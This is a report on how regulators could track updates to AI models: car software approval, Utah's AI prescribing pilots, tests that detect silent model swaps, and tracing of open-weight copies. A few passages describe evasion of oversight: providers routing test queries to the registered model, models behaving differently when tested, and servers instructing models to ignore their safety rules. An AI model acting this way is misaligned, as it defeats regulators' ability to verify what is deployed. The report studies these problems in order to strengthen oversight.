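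The maker first has to show the authority that it has a sound process for managing updates. The authority's certificate for this process lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must work out which approved systems the software affects and record its reasoning. If the update affects an approved system, such as the steering, the maker may need an extended or new approval before releasing it.

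The regulation links the approval to the car through an identification number for the software behind each approved function. For steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79, the number would be called R79SWIN. When an update requires an extension or a new approval, the maker must change the number. An inspector can plug a reader into the car's diagnostic port, get the number and compare it with the approval. (A maker that doesn't store these numbers in the car has to declare the software versions to the authority instead.)

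For each number, the maker keeps a register of all the relevant software before and after every update. The register includes data for checking that the files are intact. A common method is to calculate a short code from a file. The code changes if even one character of the file does. An authority can therefore check more than the software's name, which is all that an app's users see under China's AI scheme.

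The system still depends on the maker's judgement. If the maker decides that an update doesn't affect the approval, the number stays the same, and the inspector's reader will show nothing unusual. But the maker has to record why, and the authority can ask to see that record when it inspects the update process. New York's and California's AI laws don't clearly require developers to keep such a record for each update they judge minor.

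### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah has started to license AI to do work that normally requires a medical licence, though the state doesn't use the word "licence". Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs agreements that each suspend particular rules for one company, for up to 12 months at a time. The state can end an agreement at any point. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. In October the state added a pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI can issue new prescriptions for acne.

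Physicians check everything at first and less later on. The details differ between the pilots:

| Pilot | A physician approves each prescription | A physician reviews each one afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients (now 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines) | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | First 250 renewals | Next 1,000 renewals | Random monthly checks |
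| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | A weekly sample |

The terms for Doctronic come from the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The terms for Nolla come from Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 renewals before the company can move on, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000.

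A company therefore gets lighter supervision only if its results are good enough. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a company that misses a benchmark can't advance. Doctronic also needs the office's approval to leave the first stage. The companies send the office monthly reports, and the office is legally required to audit them.

Doctronic's agreement doesn't specify what happens if the company replaces its AI model. The system is expected to change, since the company's proposal mentions regular updates to clinical guidelines and the use of patients' outcomes in training. But the agreement names no model or version, sets no test for a new one, and doesn't require the company to return to the first stage after a replacement. A change to the proposal would need the office's written approval, but Doctronic could argue that a new model doesn't change the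 proposal, which describes only "a multi-agent AI system" and the steps it follows.

The state could reasonably reply that the proposal promises certain benchmarks, which physicians measured on the old model. The office can also prescribe further safeguards and ask for any relevant information in the monthly reports, so it could require notice of a new model without rewriting the agreement. Nolla's agreement, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lets the company or the office amend the proposal only if all parties sign. Whether this requirement applies to a new model depends on how specifically the proposal describes the old one.

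Later checks might reveal a worse model anyway, but probably not quickly. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month, and physicians review 5% of them, or 50. The old model makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases and its replacement in 3%. The reviewers would find no mistakes in about 60% of months with the old model and about 22% with the new one, and a single mistake could easily have come from either. Meanwhile, the number of patients affected would rise from about 10 a month to about 30. Reviewing the new model's first 250 renewals would reveal seven or eight mistakes on average, compared with two or three for the old one.

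Utah's Medical Licensing Board raised broader objections in April 2026, when it sent the office a letter urging it to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and now requires each group of medicines to pass the first stage separately, so a good record with blood pressure pills no longer counts towards antidepressants. The same reasoning would support repeating the first stage for a new model, which is also unproven.

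An early presentation by the State of Utah reported encouraging results for Doctronic. Physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with one another, and the system tended to be too cautious. These results apply to the version the physicians reviewed and would become less informative with every major update.

### How far the comparison holds

Device and vehicle regulators know what a product is supposed to do, which AI regulators often don't. The stroke program has one job, and its maker can measure its performance on a fixed set of scans. A car's steering has to meet the same technical rules before and after an update. Heron, the invented general model from earlier sections, might write code, explain a contract and advise someone about chest pain. Retraining it to write better code could make it worse at medicine, and its developer might never run a test that would show this.

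Testing more tasks helps, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose a regulator required Heron's developer to compare each new version with the old one on 1,000 tasks, and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm. An update that made no difference would still produce about 50 apparent declines. The developer could demand stronger evidence for each task, but then it would miss more real declines. The maker of the stroke program has only a few measures to follow, so it can test each of them thoroughly.

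The FDA's rule about purpose is just as hard to apply to general models. Looking for tumours is clearly a new use for a stroke program, but a general model has no such clear line between old and new uses, and its users find new ones without asking the developer. A change-control plan could still limit particular dangers, but only those that someone had thought to include. For instance, it could require a fresh review if a new version becomes much better at helping with cyberattacks.

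These licensing schemes also provide little evidence about internal use or open weights. They mainly cover products intended for customers, so they don't show how a regulator could track a model that a company never sells. Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect software against unauthorised changes, whereas open-weight developers publish their weights partly so that others can change them.

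The comparison works much better for narrow products built on general models. Doctronic's AI has a defined task and a list of permitted drugs, and physicians can judge whether each prescription renewal was right. The underlying model's other abilities don't matter for this purpose. Utah could measure a replacement model the same way as the original, if somebody told the office about the replacement.

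## Tests that detect unannounced changes in hosted models

A regulator can check whether a company has replaced a model without announcing it by sending the model questions and studying its answers. Since 2023, computer scientists have developed increasingly sensitive tests of this kind. The cheapest can detect tiny changes for less than a dollar a year, but their results give little information about what changed or whether it matters.

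### The GPT-4 comparison of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March version got 84.0% right and the June version 51.1%. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version no longer wrote out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it. The older GPT-3.5 improved over the same period, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

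Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability, although many people took the study as proof that it was getting worse. The study had at first tested only prime numbers, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) explains. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the March version looked far more accurate. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

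The figures above come from a revised version of the study, which used equal numbers of primes and composites. The March model still scored much higher than the June model. But the June model answered "composite" almost every time, and a model that always gave that answer would score 50%. The June score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could still work out the answer.

AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes a model's capability, what it is able to do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning can easily change the behaviour, and a slightly different prompt may still bring out the old ability. Regulators have reasons to care about both. If a model stops refusing to explain how to make a poison, the new behaviour is dangerous even if the model has learned nothing new. A model that fails to carry out a cyberattack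 when a tester asks once might still succeed with a better prompt.

Chen and colleagues also had the advantage that OpenAI had labelled the two versions differently. A regulator might not have such labels, and a change is harder to detect when the model's name stays the same.

### Model Equality Testing, step by step

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't show that anyone has changed it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole collections of answers. Their test has four steps:

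1. **Reference sample.** The tester chooses about 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue, and collects an average of ten answers to each from a trusted copy. For an open-weight model, the tester can run the published weights. For a closed model, the tester can use answers that the same service gave earlier.
2. **Endpoint sample.** The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint, the internet address where a company serves the model, and collects the same number of answers.
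3. **Distance.** The tester lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. The distance is the average number of matches between two reference answers, plus the average between two endpoint answers, minus twice the average between one of each.
4. **Test.** The tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes at the 5% level that the models differ.

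For example, suppose two reference answers match at 10 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers match at 12, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at 8. The distance is 10 + 12 − (2 × 8) = 6. If the endpoint served the reference model, all three averages would be about the same, so the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run).

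In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

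These companies weren't necessarily deceiving anyone. A provider might fail the test because it quantised a model to save money or handled a setting incorrectly. The researchers could also run Meta's published weights for comparison. A regulator couldn't do that with Heron while its weights were secret, so it would need to collect a reference sample when the developer registered, because it couldn't collect one after the developer had replaced that version.

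### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of running Model Equality Testing every hour for a year at $146 per endpoint, and the cost of its own test at $0.14. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before picking one, and some services show the highest of these probabilities. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the probabilities shown. These vary slightly between requests, so the tester averages several readings and uses a shuffling test like the one above.

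Most services don't show probabilities; only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a website that gives access to hundreds of models, returned them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a test that needs only the model's text output. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two different first words are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting at its lowest, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so the model gives the same word every time.

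An unchanged model may also give the same word three times in a row by chance. If both words are equally likely, this happens one time in four, which would cause far too many false alarms. It would happen on five separate prompts at once only about one time in 1,000, so the researchers use five prompts and query each three times.

The two studies altered small open-weight models in many ways, in some cases with a single step of fine-tuning, and measured how well the tests separate altered models from unaltered ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect.

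| Test | What the tester looks at | Score | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions from a standard benchmark | Whether the answers are right | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | The text of the answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | The first word of the answer | 0.90 | $2.20 |

(The last row comes from the second study, which used more models and a wider range of changes.)

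Both teams also monitored commercial services. The probability test flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months, and 34 of these affected open-weight models. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The border-input test found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed that in one of these, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

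Most of the other changes remain unconfirmed. When the first team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. A regulator with legal powers to demand information could use the same evidence to get fuller answers.

### When only some users get a different model

A provider can make a substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when a quantised model supplied only 20% of the answers. Asking a model its name didn't help much either, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one.

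*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a hosted model 100 ordinary user questions, which are harder for the provider to recognise as a test. It then checks how typical each answer would be for a trusted copy of the model. The method reliably caught hidden instructions to ignore safety rules but mostly missed a mild form of quantisation. It requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model.

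In one comparison, Model Equality Testing falsely flagged a provider every time because the provider's service left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the provider only 21% of the time.

In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask models for random numbers. Each model favours different numbers, so the answers can be used to tell models apart. If a different model answers 40% of requests, about eight queries are typically enough to distinguish the service from one that always uses the advertised model. If it answers 5%, about 64 queries are needed. In a stricter version with 80 queries, the test detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases.

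Those last results leave out the 54 model pairs, out of 272, that were too similar for the test to separate reliably. Many of these pairs were closely related models. This seriously limits the test's usefulness to a regulator, because an updated model is usually closely related to the version it replaces.

Resellers may also supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through the resellers. The developer may have changed nothing in such a case, so its register entry could be accurate but not describe what the reseller's customers were using.

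### How many queries a safety test needs

A regulator that detects a change will usually want to know whether the model has become less safe. This takes many more queries. Suppose that a model refused 98% of harmful requests when its developer registered it, and a tester wants to find out whether the current version refuses only 96%. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The standard approximation is:

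Queries to each version ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen error rates. Refusal rates of 0.98 and 0.96 give 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 queries to each version. The tester would expect the old version to comply with about 23 of the requests and the new one with about 46.

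| Refusal rate falls from 98% to | Queries to each version |
|---|---|
| 90% | 135 |
| 96% | 1,140 |
| 97% | 3,820 |
| 97.5% | 13,800 |
| 97.9% | 315,000 |

A tester needs three to four times as many queries to detect a change half as large. Small changes can still matter for a popular model. If users send a million harmful requests a month, a fall in the refusal rate from 98% to 97.9% means the model complies with 1,000 more of them.

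At $12 per million tokens, 1,140 answers of 500 tokens each cost a total of about $7. The harder part is writing that many distinct harmful requests and judging the answers. Rewording one request ten times doesn't count as ten independent tests, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

Much smaller tests are common in research. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used 35 harmful requests among other questions, and calculated that these requests could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 percentage points. A regulator would learn very little if a test of this size found no significant change.

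Weekly tests of 400 unchanged models at the 5% level would produce about 20 false alarms a week. Officials could lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, or about one false alarm every two or three weeks, but the test in the example above would then need about 2,480 queries to each version. A sensible compromise is to run a cheap change detector all the time and a full safety test only when the detector raises an alarm. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using their probability test this way.

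### What the tests cannot show

A change detector doesn't show whether a change is harmful. It might react to new chips in the data centre as strongly as to an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025. Some detectors can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which almost no regulator would consider a substantial modification. Officials who investigated every alarm would spend much of their time on changes that no law requires a company to report.

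The tests also usually don't reveal what caused a change. A new result could come from different weights, a quantised copy, an altered system prompt or a bug. In their reseller audit, Zhang and colleagues treat a match between an endpoint's answers and another model's fingerprint as support for a substitution rather than proof, and say that it doesn't establish the operator's intent.

The settings used in a test can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would seek extra resources or access for itself. When the model could reason before answering, its answers were almost the same as those of a copy trained on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often. A regulator could therefore pass a model in its usual mode and miss a problem that appears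 when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

A company that wants to deceive a regulator could look for the test queries and send only those to the registered model. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, even if the company didn't intend this. A test run through the developer API may miss a change to the system prompt in the company's own chatbot.

These tests work only on models that the tester can query. An outsider couldn't run them on the stronger version of Heron, because only its developer's engineers use it.

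### Version identifiers and hardware attestation

Companies could make testing easier by stating exactly which version produced each answer. Many already offer dated model names, which are supposed to stay fixed, and general names, which they can switch to newer versions. Kaplan cites a study of ChatGPT-5 that used the same general name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But customers have no practical way to check that the model behind a dated name stays the same.

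A signed identifier would make the promise more precise. The company would calculate a short code from the model's weights, as carmakers can for their software files, and attach it to each answer with a digital signature. If the code differed from the one in the register, officials would know that the company had reported a new version. The signature would prove that the company had reported the code, but not that the code belonged to the model that gave the answer. If the company lied, officials could use the signed statement as evidence.

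Any update would change the code, so the code couldn't show how much the model had changed. It would have to cover the system prompt, tools and safety filters as well as the weights.

Hardware attestation can check whether the identifier is correct. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area that the company operating the server can't secretly alter. The chip measures the software and weights loaded there and signs the result with its own key. An auditor can compare the result with the registered code without seeing the weights.

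Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip. The protected version produced about 3% less text per second when handling 64 requests at a time and about 15% less when handling one. The slowdown therefore seems manageable for a busy service, although this was a small model on a single chip.

Providers would have to adopt attestation, and auditors would have to trust the chipmaker. Auditors would also need a reliable list of approved codes and a way to inspect the software that runs the model. Attestation shows what ran on a particular machine, so a company could still send some customers to an unprotected machine unless it had to attest every answer. It could also run an unreported internal model on ordinary chips.

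Most of the tests above check only whether a service's answers are statistically consistent with a reference model. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts these tests with checks that use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's "random" choices. An auditor with the weights and the seed could rerun some requests and compare the new answers with the originals token by token, allowing for small differences between computers. For a closed model, the company would have to give the auditor access to its weights.

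A mathematical proof that the registered model produced an answer could in principle remove the need to trust either the chipmaker or an auditor. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues noted in 2025 that one method took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is much too slow for a chatbot. Such a proof also wouldn't show that the answer was safe.

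## How far open-weight models spread and whether copies can be traced

Anyone who wants to test a hosted model can send questions to a known internet address. Once Heron's developer publishes the weights, copies can run at thousands of addresses, or on computers with no internet connection. A regulator can search model-sharing websites and scan the internet for copies. If it finds a suspicious product, it can test whether the product descends from Heron.

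### From download to offline use

Most people who want an open-weight model download it from Hugging Face as a set of ordinary files. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or about 35 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte per weight. Users can run the model on their own computers with free software such as Ollama. None of this involves the developer's servers, and once downloaded, the model works without an internet connection.

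The clearest trace of a copy is its download, which Hugging Face records. Some developers require users to share information about themselves first, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with this requirement accounted for only 1.2% of 2025 downloads in a sample of the most popular models.

Any later traces stay with the user or the user's suppliers. The files sit on a disk, the program that runs the model may keep a log, and a cloud company may have a record of who rented the hardware. An official who already suspects somebody can ask for these records, but they don't help much to find a suspect. The user can also copy the files onto a colleague's hard drive, and Hugging Face will have no record of the second copy.

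### Family trees based on what uploaders declare

Hugging Face had about 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues warned that regulators could not cope with so many. By 2025 it had 1.86 million, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which collected the public information on all of them. If 1% had to be registered, officials would now receive 18,600 filings instead of 1,200.

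An uploader can tag a model with its licence, its task and the model it came from. Laufer and colleagues used the tags for source models to draw family trees. One tree starts with a language model from IBM's Granite 3.1 series and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct descendants, 13 of them compressed copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own.

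These trees show what uploaders declared, and the study didn't check whether the declared parent was the real one. A model with no parent tag may not be based on another model, or its uploader may have left the tag out. Under the EU's one-third compute rule, nearly all of these uploaders have none of a provider's duties, so they have little legal reason to tag their models thoroughly.

About a third of the models, more than 600,000, had no model card, the document that explains what a model is for and how well it works. Missing cards were much more common among models with no declared relatives. So a description is often missing for the models where a regulator would most need one to work out their origin.

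A derivative model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". In 23% of cases, the derivative listed a different task from its parent, so the parent's documentation may be of little help in understanding what the derivative does.

Licences can also change between a model and its derivatives. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found different licences in 15% of them. The change was usually from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. When Gemma derivatives carried a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such restrictions.

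A changed tag doesn't prove a violation, since the uploader may have permission or may have filled in the form carelessly. But if the original developer's restrictions still apply, the tag could mislead a company that builds on the derivative into believing that it can use the model for anything and that the model meets the EU's conditions for an open-source exemption.

Longpre and colleagues also found that documentation declined over time. Models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79% of downloads up to 2022 but less than 40% in 2025. The share of downloads from models with no documented licence rose from 17% to 31%.

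### Why downloads do not count users

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records, and their study covers 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They regard downloads as the best available measure of use, but only a proxy.

Suppose a company downloads Heron once and installs it on 500 laptops, while a software developer's automatic test downloads a fresh copy every day for a year but never uses it for real work. Hugging Face records one download for the company and 365 for the developer. Automatic tests do download models repeatedly in practice. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads a small, old Meta model whenever its developers test new code.

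The researchers corrected for some of this by counting at most one download of a model per user per day and, in much of the analysis, ignoring downloads of models more than a year old, which are often automatic. These corrections reduce overcounting, but they can't add users the download counts miss, such as those on the company's other 499 laptops. The data also covers only models that were still public when the researchers collected it. A model withdrawn after a million downloads would be missing, even though people could still be running it.

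Repackaging further complicates the count. Groups such as lmstudio-community compress and convert other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Three of these groups together accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. If Heron's developer counted only downloads of its own files, it could miss most of the people who had obtained Heron from a repackager.

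The records are more useful for deciding which models to examine. More than half of the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads, while 2,875 models accounted for about half. Officials could review that many, but they would have to look at capability as well as popularity, because many popular models only sort text or recognise images. The median download in 2025 was of a model with 406 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the 70-billion-parameter example above.

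It can also be hard to tell which country's regulator is responsible. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from unaffiliated individuals accounted for 34% of downloads and those from international or online groups for 24%. Longpre and colleagues chose not to identify individuals' countries, to protect privacy, so an authority with legal powers could learn more than the researchers did. But an online group with volunteers in ten countries may not clearly belong to any one of them.

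### Searching the internet for model servers

Some copies can be detected over the internet. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but a user can make it reachable from the internet by changing one setting, and it doesn't require a password. Security companies look for such servers by scanning public internet addresses and requesting the list of models from any Ollama server that responds.

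*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% were in China and lists the United States, Germany and France among the other leading countries. Nearly half of the servers were set up to let the model use tools, for instance to run code or call other software. At least 201 used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The number could be higher, because the researchers could see only the instructions that a server revealed.

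Most of these servers were not online all the time. Scans detected 36% of them only once, while 13% accounted for about three-quarters of all detections. The total could also count some machines more than once, because internet providers often give home users a new address.

Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) shows how much a count can shrink on closer inspection. In one day that September, the company found 21,100 exposed servers. More than half were on one of Amazon's networks, and many of these offered dozens of unrelated services at once, which suggested they were decoys set up to study attackers. Censys removed the likely decoys and sent two harmless questions to each of the roughly 10,600 servers that remained. About 1,500 answered at least one.

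Later scans used different methods. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), by an independent researcher, used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and compared its result with an earlier search by the security group Cisco Talos. The security company Rapid7 ran the most recent scan, as reported in KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026).

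| When | Method | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Shodan search | 1,139 |
| One day in September 2025 | Direct scan of every port | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| 293 days in 2025 | Repeated scans, counting every server ever seen | 175,108 |
| April 2026 | Shodan search | More than 25,000 |
| 10 November 2026 | Single scan | 7,675 |

Officials can't safely conclude from these counts whether the number of servers rose or fell. Depending on which rows they compare, the counts show a 22-fold rise in seven months or a fall of more than a quarter in just over a year. Part of the rise in the Shodan figures came from better indexing by the search engine, and the single scans may have covered different places. Over a quarter of the servers Censys found in 2025 were not on Ollama's usual port, the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections, so a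 scan of that port alone would have missed them.

Broader counts can include systems that don't contain a model. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 internet addresses with exposed AI software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. But the figure covers 44 products, and 113,926 of the addresses ran n8n, which connects software services and doesn't need to contain a model.

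All of these scans miss nearly every private copy, because home routers and company firewalls normally block connections that nobody inside the network has requested. If a firm ran Heron on 5,000 laptops with Ollama's default settings, a scan of the whole internet would find none of them. A count of exposed servers, after removing decoys and duplicates, is therefore a lower bound on the number of computers running models, and the true number could be many times larger.

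Even when a scan finds a server, the server's list of models may be misleading. Rapid7 found models called "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" or "claude-3-opus" listed on exposed servers, although OpenAI and Anthropic have never published their weights. They were probably small models that someone had renamed. On 79% of the servers, the list included at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud and isn't on the server. Asking a model what it is isn't reliable either. When Censys queried one server, the output identified the model as ChatGPT, based on GPT-4.

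Finding out who runs a server is harder still. SentinelLABS could not determine what kind of network 16% to 19% of the servers were on, depending on how it classified them. For the rest, an address usually leads to an internet provider or a cloud company, and officials would have to ask that company for the customer's name. Rapid7 found signs that outsiders had accessed 55% of the servers in its scan, so the customer may not know what other people use the server for.

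### How capable the best open-weight models are

The difficulty of finding copies matters more because open-weight models are now only slightly weaker than the models regulators already know about. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

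Kimi was closer still when Moonshot launched it as a hosted model in October. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Moonshot published the weights in November.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a similar estimate over a longer period, with an average gap of four months since January 2026. That is roughly the current length of NTIA's "policymaking runway", the time officials have to prepare. They may have a little longer, because public benchmarks seem to overstate open-weight models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One possible reason is that developers train their models on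 material similar to the public questions.

Open-weight models can already do things that concern regulators. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

However, few of the exposed servers run the strongest models. Kimi K2, an older model in the same series, has a trillion parameters and would take up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. In the 2025 Censys scan, only about one running model in 1,400 was larger than that, and most took up less than 5 gigabytes. Running a model as large as Kimi K2 at a useful speed requires expensive hardware, which many users will rent from a cloud company that knows who is paying. The most capable copies may therefore be easier to trace than the small ones, at least until smaller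 models become as capable.

### Comparing the weights

Suppose officials find a product and want to know whether it descends from Heron. If they can get its weights, they can compare them with Heron's published ones.

The officials can identify an exact copy just by comparing short codes calculated from the files, as with car software. This method fails once somebody fine-tunes or compresses the model.

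For a modified copy, the officials can line up the corresponding weights and measure how closely they follow the same pattern. The usual measure is the correlation, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the modification shifts the weights in random directions, then:

Correlation ≈ 1 ÷ √(1 + r²)

Here r is the typical size of the change divided by the typical size of the original weights. A fine-tune that changes the weights by 5% gives a correlation of 1 ÷ √1.0025, or 0.999. If compression changes them by 10%, the correlation is still 0.995. Even changes as large as the original weights would leave a correlation of 0.71.

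If two companies each train a model from scratch, the correlation between the models' weights should be close to zero. In a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 17 million numbers, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.0002 (1 ÷ 4,096). A correlation of 0.999 is so much higher that false alarms are hardly a concern. Ordinary fine-tuning should therefore leave the evidence almost intact.

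A high correlation doesn't show which model came first, so the officials would also need dated files or the companies' training records. Two start-ups that each fine-tune Heron will end up with similar weights, although neither copied the other. The method also can't detect distillation, because a model trained on Heron's answers doesn't contain Heron's weights.

The main obstacle to tracing copies is access to their weights. Officials could compare the weights of derivatives on Hugging Face with those of possible parent models without asking anyone, because both sets of files are public. They could fill in many of the missing parent tags this way. Hugging Face could do so more easily, though the laws described so far don't require it to. But a company that offers a hosted product, such as Cursor's coding model Composer 2, can keep its weights secret, so outsiders can examine only the product's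 answers.

### Comparing the answers

Related models tend to give similar answers, so a tester can look for signs that the product is related to Heron by sending the same prompts to both and to several unrelated models. The unrelated models are essential because all good language models agree on many answers. For example, if every model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", that agreement is not evidence that the product and Heron are related.

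In an invented example, the tester gives each model 1,000 prompts and compares the first word of each answer. Ten unrelated models match Heron's first word between 44% and 51% of the time, and the product matches it 62% of the time. With that many prompts, chance typically shifts such a percentage by about 1.6 points, so the product's 11-point lead over the closest unrelated model is very unlikely to be luck.

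High agreement between two models' answers could also come from similar training data rather than copying. Distillation could produce it too, which makes comparing answers more sensitive than comparing weights but less specific. A light fine-tune for customer service may leave most of a copy's answers to general questions unchanged, but heavy training on legal documents, or a long system prompt, could lower the agreement to the range seen between unrelated models.

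The random-number test from the previous section struggled to separate some closely related models, and that resemblance is useful for tracing descent. But the test also confused some models that were not close relatives, so a match can't prove descent. The most sensitive change detectors don't help here, because they would show that nearly every derivative differs from Heron.

A regulator that searched widely would get many false matches. If a test wrongly links two unrelated models 1% of the time, comparing 2,000 products with 50 well-known open-weight models would take 100,000 comparisons and produce about 1,000 false matches. Comparing models' answers is therefore better for deciding whose weights to ask for than for proving a case.

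### Fingerprints placed before release

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by adding a fingerprint before release, which means training the model to give particular odd answers to a few secret prompts. If a product later gives the same answers, it probably contains the developer's weights, even if it has a different name. A tester only needs to be able to send prompts to the product, but the developer has to share the secret ones.

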